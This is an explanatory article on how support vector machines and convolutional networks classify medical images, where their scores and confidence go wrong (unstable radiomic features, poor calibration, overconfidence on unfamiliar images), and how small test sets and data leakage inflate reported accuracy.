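# Errors of support vector machines and convolutional networks in medical imaging, and how clinicians detect them

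## How the two classifiers turn a medical image into a diagnosis

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns an image to a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most of the research on the subject involves two kinds. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and it usually works on measurements that people have chosen to take from the image. A convolutional neural network (CNN) works directly on the pixels and learns its own image features, as layers of small filters. Both can do well in testing and still fail on patients, largely because of how each one reaches its answer. This section follows a single X-ray, from a patient with a cough and a fever, through each of them.

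### The X-ray in a support vector machine

An SVM receives a list of numbers rather than the image itself. Bini, Pica and colleagues (2021) describe the usual steps in *Artificial Intelligence in Thyroid Field*. A clinician outlines the region of interest, software measures features inside the outline (shape, grey levels), and an expert picks the features worth keeping. In older computer-aided diagnosis, these features were close to the signs that clinicians look for. Radiomics, the automated extraction of measurements from scans, takes 200 or more per image, many of them texture measures with no everyday name. For the patient with the cough, the list might include the average brightness of the lower right lung, the difference in brightness between the two lungs, and thirty measures of texture.

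Xi, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Lung Diseases from Exhaled Aerosols*, give a small example that shows every step. Their images were computer simulations of the particle pattern that a person with asthma would breathe out onto a filter. They divided each image into a six-by-six grid and calculated each cell's fractal dimension, a number for how irregular a pattern is. They dropped the four corner cells, which never varied, leaving 32 numbers per image, or one point in a 32-dimensional space. Later steps could use only these numbers, not any other information in the image.

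Training means finding a boundary between the two groups of points. In the simplest case the boundary is flat, and the classifier computes

f(x) = β·x + β₀

The SVM multiplies each measurement in the list x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It classifies the image as pneumonia if the total is positive and as no pneumonia if the total is negative. Many flat boundaries may separate the same training images, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest empty strip on either side. The distance from the boundary to the edge of the strip, called the margin, equals 1/‖β‖, where β is the list of weights, so the widest strip has the smallest weights.

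Real patients overlap, and often no boundary separates them cleanly. The training procedure therefore allows violations at a price:

minimise ½‖β‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(β·xᵢ + β₀) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here yᵢ is +1 for a training image with pneumonia and −1 for one without, and ξᵢ measures how far image i lies past its own side's edge of the strip. It is zero if the image is not past that edge, between 0 and 1 if the image is inside the strip but on its own side of the boundary, and more than 1 if the image is on the wrong side. The penalty C determines how heavily these values count against a boundary. With a high C, the boundary shifts to fit almost every training image, including odd or mislabelled ones, while a low C keeps the strip wide and allows some training images to fall on the wrong side.

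The same classifier has a second form, which shows where its answers come from:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training images, and b is the constant from before. The kernel K measures the similarity between training image xᵢ and the new image x, and αᵢ is the weight of that training image, which is at most C. The weight is zero for every training image outside the strip on the correct side. The remaining images, which lie on that edge of the strip, inside it or on the wrong side, are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting all the other images and retraining would give the same result.

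If K is an ordinary dot product, the boundary is flat. Xi and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which allows a curved boundary. The kernel equals 1 for two identical lists of measurements and falls towards 0 as the lists become more different. The setting γ controls how quickly this value falls, and a large γ lets the boundary curve tightly around single training cases. Xi and colleagues set C to 100 and γ to 1/32.

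Suppose there are only two support vectors, an X-ray with pneumonia and a healthy one, each with a weight of 1. The patient's X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.3 to the second, and b is −0.1. Then f(x) = 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4, and because f(x) is positive, the output is pneumonia. The 0.4 is a signed score, not a probability, and converting it to a percentage takes a further step that has its own errors.

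### The X-ray in a convolutional network

A CNN receives the X-ray as a grid of brightness values, which developers often shrink to a few hundred pixels a side. The first layer holds a set of filters, each a tiny grid of numbers, say three by three. The program slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the nine filter values by the nine pixels beneath them and adds the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map.

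Take a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an even patch of lung the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over the edge of a rib, where the pixels are 10 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. This filter responds to vertical edges that run from dark to bright. The next step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero, so an edge running from bright to dark drops out of this map and needs another filter to pick it up. Bini and colleagues write the whole layer as

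Xₖ^ℓ = σ(Wₖ^(ℓ−1) ∗ X^(ℓ−1) + bₖ^ℓ)

where X^(ℓ−1) is the previous layer's output, W the filter, ∗ the sliding multiplication, b a constant and σ the ReLU. Many networks then pool: they keep only the largest value in each small block of the map, which shrinks the grid. The next layer runs its filters over the result. Several layers in, a single number depends on a large part of the original X-ray and can respond to a combination of edges and textures, perhaps the blurred border of the heart or a whitened patch of lung. Nobody assigns these roles.

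At the end, the program arranges the values in the last maps into one long list, and one or more "fully connected" layers combine them into a raw score for each category. The softmax function converts the raw scores zᵢ into positive numbers that add up to one by dividing each e^zᵢ by the sum of all the e^zⱼ. If the X-ray gets 2.0 for pneumonia and 0.5 for no pneumonia, the output is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 82% pneumonia. Softmax does not ensure that 82% of patients with this output have pneumonia, even though the output looks like a probability.

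The network learns its filter values through gradient descent. It begins with random values, or with values from earlier training on other pictures, and processes a batch of images with known labels. A loss function scores the outputs, usually by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives an 82% probability of pneumonia, the loss is 0.20 when the patient has pneumonia and 1.71 when the patient does not. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each filter value and weight to lower the loss, then moves each one a small step that way. There may be millions of these values, and the program repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, the network can lower it by using any pixel pattern that goes along with the label, even one unrelated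 to the lungs or infection.

Bini and colleagues regard the need for large training datasets as the main drawback of this approach, and judge SVMs simpler, easier to interpret and more effective where experts can already say which visual features matter. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) compared several CNN designs with a linear SVM on magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain. The SVM used measurements at each point of the scan, and the CNNs did no better. This supports some caution about assuming that the more complex classifier will perform better. Network designs have advanced since then, so the result is dated, but research groups with a few hundred scans still have to choose between the two classifiers.

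### Training, validation and test sets

A flexible enough classifier can fit its training images perfectly and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the training set to determine the weights and the validation set to choose the settings that training does not adjust. In an SVM these are C and γ; in a CNN they are the number of filters, the size of each gradient step and when to stop training. Developers should use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the finished classifier does on new cases. Wen and colleagues split their data at the very beginning and left the test sets untouched until the end of peer review.

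Medical datasets are often too small to spare a good test set, so many teams use k-fold cross-validation instead. They divide the data into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat until every part has been tested, and average the results. Xi and colleagues used ten parts. Their SVM assigned all 108 images in a first dataset to the correct one of four grades of asthma, and 99.1% of the 324 images in a second, with three errors. However, every image came from variations on one simulated airway. The cross-validation showed that the SVM could tell four versions of that airway apart as breathing and particle size changed, but it did not test the SVM on another patient.

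### Counting right and wrong answers

Both classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the decision threshold, the score above which the program flags a patient. A healthy patient whose score is above the threshold is a false positive, and a diseased patient whose score is below it is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. The table uses invented counts to compare two thresholds applied to the same scores from 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia.

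| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 225 | 675 | 92% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold, without changing the classifier itself, finds twelve more cases of pneumonia and raises 135 more false alarms. Which row is better depends on how much harm a missed pneumonia does compared with an unnecessary follow-up, and that is a medical judgement. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here because it is 89% in the first row, while a program that declared every patient free of pneumonia without analysing the images would reach 90%.

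To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,000 X-rays form 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, and an AUC of 0.90 means the classifier puts 81,000 of them in the right order. Because the AUC depends only on this order, halving every score leaves it unchanged, although at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would then flag nobody.

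Judging a classifier requires several of these numbers together, and papers often leave some out. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 80.3% of 127 studies of classifiers for photographs of the mouth reported sensitivity, but only 44.1% reported specificity and 30.7% reported AUC. When specificity is missing, a high sensitivity may only reflect a low threshold. Only 16.5% of the studies gave confidence intervals, which show how much a result could be due to chance.

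### Where each classifier is in use in 2026

Researchers moved quickly from SVMs to CNNs. In the ultrasound studies that *Artificial intelligence for ovarian cancer diagnosis via ultrasound* covers, SVMs and other classical methods made up about 85% of the work between 2014 and 2018. CNNs first appeared in 2020 and accounted for 78% by 2024. Of 34 studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, 23 used a CNN and one used an SVM.

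SVMs are still used where data are scarce or the measurements are already available, as in radiomics and brain-imaging research. They also serve as the last stage of some deep networks, where the CNN extracts the features and the SVM uses them to separate the classes. Their share is modest even in brain imaging. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from October 2026, covers 213 studies, of which only 14 used SVMs or other classical methods. Classical methods are more common in small fields. *From Image-Guided Surgery to Computer-Assisted Real-Time Diagnosis with Hyperspectral and Multispectral Imaging* covers 13 AI studies of gynaecological cancer that used cameras recording many wavelengths of light. Eleven of them relied on classical methods alone, though only two of those 11 used an SVM.

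The best official count of products on the market comes from the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of authorised devices that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the list on 15 October 2026 and counted 1,614 authorisations up to the end of June, 1,230 of them (76.2%) in radiology. These totals count new versions of a product separately. After merging them, Alshahrani had 1,195 devices across all specialties. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in, which may sharpen a picture without diagnosing anything. The list doesn't record the type of classifier, and it is not comprehensive, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. It also doesn't show how many hospitals use a product, since authorisation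 only permits a company to sell it.

CNNs remain the most widely used models for reading radiological images, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review from March 2026. The main alternative is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how patches across the whole image relate to each other. Transformers usually need more data and computing power, which has limited their use in clinics. They are still the fastest-growing group in the brain tumour review, accounting for 20 of its 213 studies, and many designs combine them with CNNs.

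Some imaging products now also use foundation models, which are large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that only one product with such a model, Aidoc's CARE1, had FDA clearance as of 2025. In September 2026 DeepHealth announced clearance for another, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The newer models have not been tested more thoroughly. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* and could confirm independent external validation, meaning a test on data from outside the development set, in 24.5%. Ten studies (1.4%) reported anything on calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies)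 or on uncertainty.

### Where errors can enter

Suppose a radiologist sees "pneumonia, 82%" beside a patient's X-ray. The figure may be overconfident, since softmax produces a percentage for any image, even one unlike everything in the training set. The product's advertised accuracy may come from a test that was too small or that included images used in training. The network may have relied on a shortcut, such as a marker that one hospital puts on its films, and hardly used the lungs. Its training labels may have been wrong, or wrong more often for patients like this one. The hospital may also have bought a new X-ray machine whose images differ from those used in training. If the radiologist sees clear lungs but accepts the pneumonia diagnosis anyway, the error is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite other evidence against it.

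## How each classifier produces wrong scores and misplaced confidence

Even when a team labels every training image correctly and tests its classifier honestly, errors in the computation itself can give a patient the wrong score or attach a misleading percentage to the right diagnosis. In an SVM, these errors often start in the measurements, before the classifier runs. A CNN can introduce them when the software shrinks the image and at later steps, including the final conversion of scores into percentages.

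### Unstable measurements in an SVM

An SVM works only from its list of measurements, so a change in any of them moves the patient's point, even if nothing in the patient has changed. The measurements can change with the outline drawn on the scan. Suppose a radiologist outlines 1,000 pixels of lung with an average brightness of 60, and a colleague's outline takes in another 100 pixels of rib with a brightness of 200. The average rises to about 73. *Radiomics feature reproducibility under inter-rater variability in segmentations of CT images* (Haarburger, Müller-Franzes and colleagues, 2020) compared the outlines that four expert readers drew around lung, kidney and liver lesions. Some radiomic features hardly depended on who drew the outline, while others reproduced poorly.

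Software settings also affect texture measurements. Programs usually sort grey levels into bins before measuring texture. Neighbouring pixels with values of 24 and 26 fall into different bins if the bins are 25 wide, but into the same bin if they are 50 wide. A texture measure that counts changes between neighbours therefore gives different values for the same image depending on bin width. According to *How AI-based techniques for brain tumour diagnosis can address data variability*, such disagreements on identical data are frequent.

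The scanner can have a much larger effect. In *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) scanned a box of 28 materials, such as rice, sand and wood, on five CT systems at three radiation doses each. They copied the same outlines onto every image so that differences in outlining could not affect the results. When they rescanned the box on the same machine minutes later, 97.1% of the results for 93 features were repeatable. They measured agreement between doses and between machines with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and close to 0 for none. It averaged 0.945 between doses on one machine but 0.157 between machines, where no feature exceeded 0.90. A hospital that tested these features only on its own scanner would have missed the disagreement between machines.

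Studies of patients support the findings from the box of rice. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reconstructed CT scans of the same patients' liver metastases with different doses, slice thicknesses and software settings. Only 11% of the features stayed reproducible, and slice thickness made the most difference. Outlining organs automatically instead of by hand reduces variation only slightly. *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in Four Abdominal Organs* reports a median variation across four scans of 10.0% to 17.5% of a feature's average value with manual outlines and 8.9% to 15.5% with automatic ones. Statistical corrections for differences between sites help, but Pozzi and colleagues judge them incomplete.

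An SVM can produce wrong scores even from stable measurements if their scales differ. Suppose two lesions have volumes of 5,000 and 5,100 cubic millimetres and texture values of 0.2 and 0.9. The Gaussian kernel depends on the squared distance between them, which is 100² + 0.7², or 10,000.49. The texture difference contributes almost nothing to this distance, even though it may be the one that matters medically. Developers usually avoid this by subtracting each feature's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. The program must use the same training values for every new patient, because recalculating them at another hospital would change the meaning of each score.

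### A badly placed boundary

Poor choices of the settings C and γ can make an SVM inaccurate even when its measurements are sound. The Gaussian kernel gives two images at a distance of 1 from each other a similarity of 0.99 if γ is 0.01, 0.61 if γ is 0.5 and 0.00005 if γ is 10. If γ is very small, nearly all images get a similarity close to 1 and the boundary can barely bend. If γ is very large, each training image influences only its immediate surroundings, so the SVM can classify the whole training set correctly and still give almost every new patient the same score, the constant b.

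That constant, b, can make the SVM miss disease. With 100 training X-rays that show pneumonia, 900 that do not, an extremely narrow kernel and C of at least 1.8, b is (100 − 900)/1,000 = −0.8. The SVM then classifies nearly every new patient as free of pneumonia, so its sensitivity is close to zero.

A sensible γ also depends on the number of measurements. If they are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two patients averages 2 per measurement, or 64 for 32 measurements. The asthma simulation in the previous section used 32 measurements and a γ of 1/32, which would give a similarity of e⁻², or 0.14, at that distance. A γ of 0.5 would give e⁻³², which is effectively zero.

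Lowering C stops the boundary from bending to fit mislabelled X-rays, but if C is too low, the SVM may miss a real but uncommon form of the disease. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the choice of kernel and penalty is crucial for avoiding overfitting when features greatly outnumber samples. This is usually the case in radiomics. Pozzi and colleagues cite an analysis of 116 radiomics studies in which the median training set had 150 patients, while a standard pipeline extracts hundreds or thousands of features.

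Rare diseases cause a further problem because the SVM adds up its penalties over all training images. Where the classes overlap, 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 20 without might have practically identical measurements, so all 50 must get the same score. A score of −1 gives each pneumonia case a penalty of 2, for a total of 60, while a score of +1 gives each healthy case a penalty of 2, for a total of 40. The SVM therefore classifies the region as pneumonia. If the training set had only a tenth as many pneumonia cases, the region would contain 3 of them and the same 20 healthy ones. The total penalties would then be 6 and 40, and the SVM would classify the region as "no pneumonia". The boundary would move towards the rare class, and the SVM would be more likely to miss pneumonia patients near it.

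The SVM has worked as designed, but it minimizes a penalty that counts every error equally, which suits medicine badly. The usual remedy is to penalize errors on the rare class more heavily. In *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026) used 173 brain scans with tumour and 51 that showed only the effects of treatment. They weighted errors in inverse proportion to each class's frequency for several classifiers, including an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The rare class was the less dangerous one, so an unweighted boundary would have tended to cause false alarms by classifying treatment effects as tumour. They did not report how far the weights moved the boundary.

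### From an SVM score to a probability

Dividing an SVM's score by ‖β‖ gives the distance from the boundary, so with the score of 0.4 from the previous section's example, the patient's point lies 40% of the way from the boundary to the edge of the strip.

To turn such scores into probabilities, Platt (1999) proposed training the SVM first and then fitting an S-shaped curve to its scores:

P(pneumonia | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f(x) + B))

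Platt scaling converts a support vector machine's score f into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)). A is normally negative, so higher scores give higher probabilities. As Lin, Lin and Weng describe in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, the program chooses the A and B that minimise the log loss on images with known diagnoses, but it uses targets slightly less extreme than 1 and 0. With 100 positive and 900 negative images, the target is 101/102 (0.990) for positive images and 1/902 (0.001) for negative ones.

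If A is −2 and B is 0, the patient's score of 0.4 becomes 69%. If A is −1 and B is 0.5, the same score becomes 48%, which indicates no pneumonia even though the positive score indicates pneumonia. Scikit-learn's *1.4. Support Vector Machines* warns that the software's probabilities may be inconsistent with its scores in this way. The curve needs scores from images that the SVM did not train on, because training pushes the training images towards the correct side of the strip. Scikit-learn gets these scores through cross-validation.

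Fitting Platt's curve can also go wrong. Lin and colleagues found that his published pseudocode calculated one quantity incorrectly and could cause numerical overflow. Even after they corrected the calculation, the procedure produced an average of 589 overflow errors on one of their two test datasets and sometimes failed to return a decent curve. LIBSVM, the library that scikit-learn's SVM is built on, has used their replacement since version 2.6, so a developer using current tools is unlikely to encounter this problem.

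A more lasting weakness is that the curve describes the patients used to fit it. *Multimodal MRI-based radiomics model for predicting short-term efficacy in nasopharyngeal carcinoma* reports the Brier score of an SVM that predicted whether a throat cancer would respond completely to treatment. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It was 0.052 on the training patients, 0.114 on the test patients and 0.143 on an external group. The study describes the probabilities as reliable, which seems generous because the score nearly tripled from the training patients to the external group, and because it reflects both calibration and how well the model separates patients who respond completely from those who don't. Still, many radiomics papers report no measure of calibration. Pozzi and colleagues cite a group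 of studies on human papillomavirus in throat cancer in which 5% reported one.

### Lost detail and small pixel changes in a CNN

CNNs don't need hand-picked measurements, but shrinking an image before classification can erase small lesions. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, resized every brain slice to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CNNs. If software shrinks a chest X-ray from 2,240 pixels wide to 224 by averaging, each new pixel replaces a block of 10 by 10. A 3-by-3-pixel speck of calcium that is 100 grey levels brighter than its surroundings then raises a single new pixel by 9 levels, which noise or the edge of a blood vessel could easily match. If the speck straddles four blocks, it raises each new pixel by even less. Pneumonia across a whole lobe, 800 pixels wide, is still 80 pixels wide after shrinking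 and easy to find. Training cannot recover the lost detail, so the acceptable amount of shrinking depends on the smallest lesion that the program must detect.

A second weakness is that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that, for a small change, each pixel affects the pneumonia score with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 to 1. One grey level out of 255 is then a change of about 0.004, which nobody would notice. If every pixel moves by one level in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 2, enough to take the output from 27% to 73% pneumonia. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.009.

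This is why carefully aimed changes can reverse a diagnosis while ordinary noise of the same size usually does nothing. Larger accidental changes also cause errors. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption to photographs of skin lesions, including noise, blur, changed brightness, black corners and stray characters. Corruptions that raised the error rate also tended to make the confidence scores less accurate.

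### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The calculation sorts test images into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the network gave to the category it chose. It then averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring their direction and weighting each by the bin's share of the images. Suppose that 60 of 100 X-rays have an average confidence of 95% and the network classifies 51 of them, or 85%, correctly. The other 40 have an average confidence of 65%, and it classifies 28, or 70%, correctly. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

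The training loss explains why convolutional networks are so often overconfident. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and the network scores pneumonia at 2 and no pneumonia at 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.018, though the answer was already right. Once the network classifies its training images correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by spreading the scores further apart. This raises the network's confidence on new images without a matching rise in accuracy.

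Researchers found this overconfidence in the CNNs of the 2010s, but results for newer networks are mixed. Hekler and colleagues tested newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found them underconfident. That pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images (breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays), where old and new CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than vision transformers. But architecture may matter less than pretraining. *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology* reports an ECE of 0.044 for the CNN ResNet50, 0.082 for an ordinary vision transformer, and only 0.025 for MedSigLIP, a transformer pretrained on medical images.

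CNNs in 2026 studies were mostly fairly well calibrated. Li and Oluwadare's four CNNs had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.023 and 0.038 on brain scans of patients absent from training. Their ECEs fell below 0.01 when the training set included other slices from the same patients, so a flawed test can make calibration, as well as accuracy, look better than it is. The chest X-ray networks in *MultiCaRe-Thorax* all had ECEs below 0.10. Nayak and Panicker (2026), in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer*, found that pretrained CNNs were well calibrated on microscope images of breast tissue. Calibration was weaker for a CNN trained from scratch and for some networks on a set of only 780 ultrasound images.

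A low ECE can hide confident errors because it is an average. The lung CT classifier in *MLHNet-Lung*, which combines a CNN with a transformer, had an ECE of 0.041, yet six of its wrong answers had a confidence above 70%. A useless program can also have a low ECE. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and the program outputs "no pneumonia, 90%" for everyone, its ECE is zero. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn and is sensitive to small test sets. They report the Brier score alongside it because the Brier score needs no bins and also penalises a failure to separate the classes.

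The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 88% to 73%. Developers choose T using images kept out of training. Scaling changes the stated confidence but not the diagnosis, so it doesn't correct wrong answers. On ImageNet it reduced the ECE of one modern CNN from 0.094 to 0.016, according to Hekler and colleagues. It also worked well on the skin lesions but helped less on the other three medical sets. On heavily corrupted photographs it sometimes made a network's calibration worse, because the best T for clean images was wrong for damaged ones.

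Platt scaling can help classifiers other than SVMs. Christodoulou and colleagues chose a model that combines many decision trees, and Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.275 to 0.084. The class weights may have caused part of the original error, since they make a classifier behave as though both classes were equally common. The test set had only 45 scans, so neither figure is precise.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested which methods of correcting a network's confidence still work when the images change. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them on images from other scanners, populations or staining methods. Starting from a large pretrained model and averaging the outputs of several networks worked best. For single networks, including some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the correction also helped, but it often made calibration worse on images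 like those used in training.

### Images unlike any in training

If someone sends a knee X-ray to a pneumonia program by mistake, a support vector machine and a convolutional network will both still return a diagnosis, but one may report high confidence and the other low.

In an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between two images falls toward zero as the distance between them grows. With γ = 0.5, it is exp(−0.5 × 1²) = 0.61 at a distance of 1 and exp(−0.5 × 4²) = 0.0003 at a distance of 4. If a new image is far from every support vector, all the terms in the sum are close to zero, so f(x) is close to b. Such images all get nearly the same score and the same diagnosis, even if one shows a knee and another a hand or an empty table.

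How that answer looks to a doctor depends on b. With the Platt curve used earlier (A = −2, B = 0), a b of −0.1 becomes a 45% probability of pneumonia, which at least looks uncertain. The −0.8 from the unbalanced training set becomes 17%, which looks mildly reassuring. Radial basis function networks sum the same kernels but have no constant and end in a softmax. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, far from the training data, the confidence of these networks approaches an even split between the categories, or 50% each when there are two.

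A ReLU network has no term that fades with distance. Its raw scores can keep growing, and softmax converts scores of (2, 0) into 88% and scores of (10, 0) into 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that this is the normal behaviour of such networks. A ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within region l its scores follow a flat formula, f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ. Suppose that no Vˡ has two identical rows. Then for almost any input x, and any ε > 0 however small, there is a factor α > 0 and a category k such that

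e^(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε

As α grows without limit, the confidence in one category tends to 100%.

This happens because multiplying x by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α. The condition on the rows excludes the case where two categories' scores rise at exactly the same rate, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by a fixed T.

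The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without bound, but pixel values cannot, as Hein and colleagues point out. Take an X-ray whose brightest pixel is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with scores of (2, 0), and suppose that the constants aˡ are zero and the image stays in one region. Reaching (10, 0) would mean multiplying every pixel by 5, but the scale allows only a doubling, which gives (4, 0), or 98%. The theorem shows that nothing in the standard design lowers confidence as images become stranger, but it does not prove that a CNN will be certain about the knee. Experiments are needed to show what happens within the permitted range. In *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) searched through slightly altered noise images, all with valid pixel values, and found high-confidence answers from standard networks and from most methods designed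 to prevent such answers.

How an SVM scores an unfamiliar image depends on its kernel. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, so its score grows with distance from that boundary, and Platt's curve then pushes the probability towards 0% or 100%. A Gaussian kernel does not prevent this overconfidence if the unfamiliar image produces ordinary measurements. A knee X-ray, for example, might have the same average brightness and texture values as a chest X-ray. Its point would then land among the training cases, and the SVM would score it like any chest X-ray.

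Meinke and Hein changed the network to guarantee low confidence on inputs far from the training data. Their method estimates how common images like the new one are in the training set and in a broad collection of other pictures. When the second estimate is much higher, the network's output moves towards an even split across the categories, and a formula gives the distance from the training data at which this must happen. The chosen category never changes, so accuracy on the original task stays the same. They tested the method on small pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. A hospital would need similar tests on medical scans, where unfamiliar images may differ only subtly from familiar ones.

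## Accuracy inflated by small test sets and data leakage

A flawed test can make a classifier's published accuracy higher than its accuracy on patients. The test may have included so few patients that a good result was luck, or information from the test images may have reached the training process (data leakage). Both faults affect SVMs and CNNs.

### Sampling error

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer for 75% of patients in the long run. A team that tests it on 100 patients will rarely count exactly 75 right answers. If the patients are independent of each other, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a weighted coin. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

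√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.043

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of test patients. About 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the true value, which is 7 percentage points either way. Roughly one test in 20 would therefore measure 82% or more. With 20 patients the range widens to 16 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many patients.

Sensitivity is even less certain because it is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If 10 of the 100 test patients have pneumonia and the true sensitivity is 80%, the same 90% range is 6 to 10 detected cases.

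Real errors are larger than this calculation suggests. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared cross-validated accuracies on brain images with accuracies on data held back from the whole procedure. The 5% to 95% range of the differences extended at least 10 percentage points either way. One reason is that many scans in such studies come from the same person, so 100 scans carry less information than scans of 100 separate patients would. Training also adds variation, because a different sample produces a different classifier. The median sample size in the 642 brain-imaging studies Varoquaux counted was 89.

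Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of cross-validated accuracy from how much it varies between folds. The models tested on different folds share training data, so this understates the uncertainty. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most about 70% of the correct width.

Wide margins of error can also lead a team to report a flattering result unintentionally. Varoquaux used scans of one person's brain activity while the person looked at faces or places, and swapped the two labels in every second session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, almost 50 ordinary variants of SVMs and logistic regression, a similar classifier, scored between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, one variant scored 71%. A team that tried several variants on a small dataset and published the best result could report a similar figure for a classifier that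 was no better than chance.

### Testing for depression on 20 people or 1,868

Brain-imaging studies with more participants tend to report lower accuracy, although more training data should improve it. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, investigated whether sample size could explain this. They started from a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using MRI scans. Accuracy on a large independent test set was between 60% and 65%, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

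Flint and colleagues used scans of 1,868 people from the competition, half of them with depression. They trained a linear SVM on the 58,255 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that varied between brains, and its accuracy on the whole sample was 61%. To imitate small studies, they then drew random samples of 4 to 150 people, 1,000 of each size, and cross-validated a new SVM on each sample by leaving out one person at a time. With 20 people, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. With 100 people, it still ranged from 35% to 81%, although the abstract gives 75% as the maximum.

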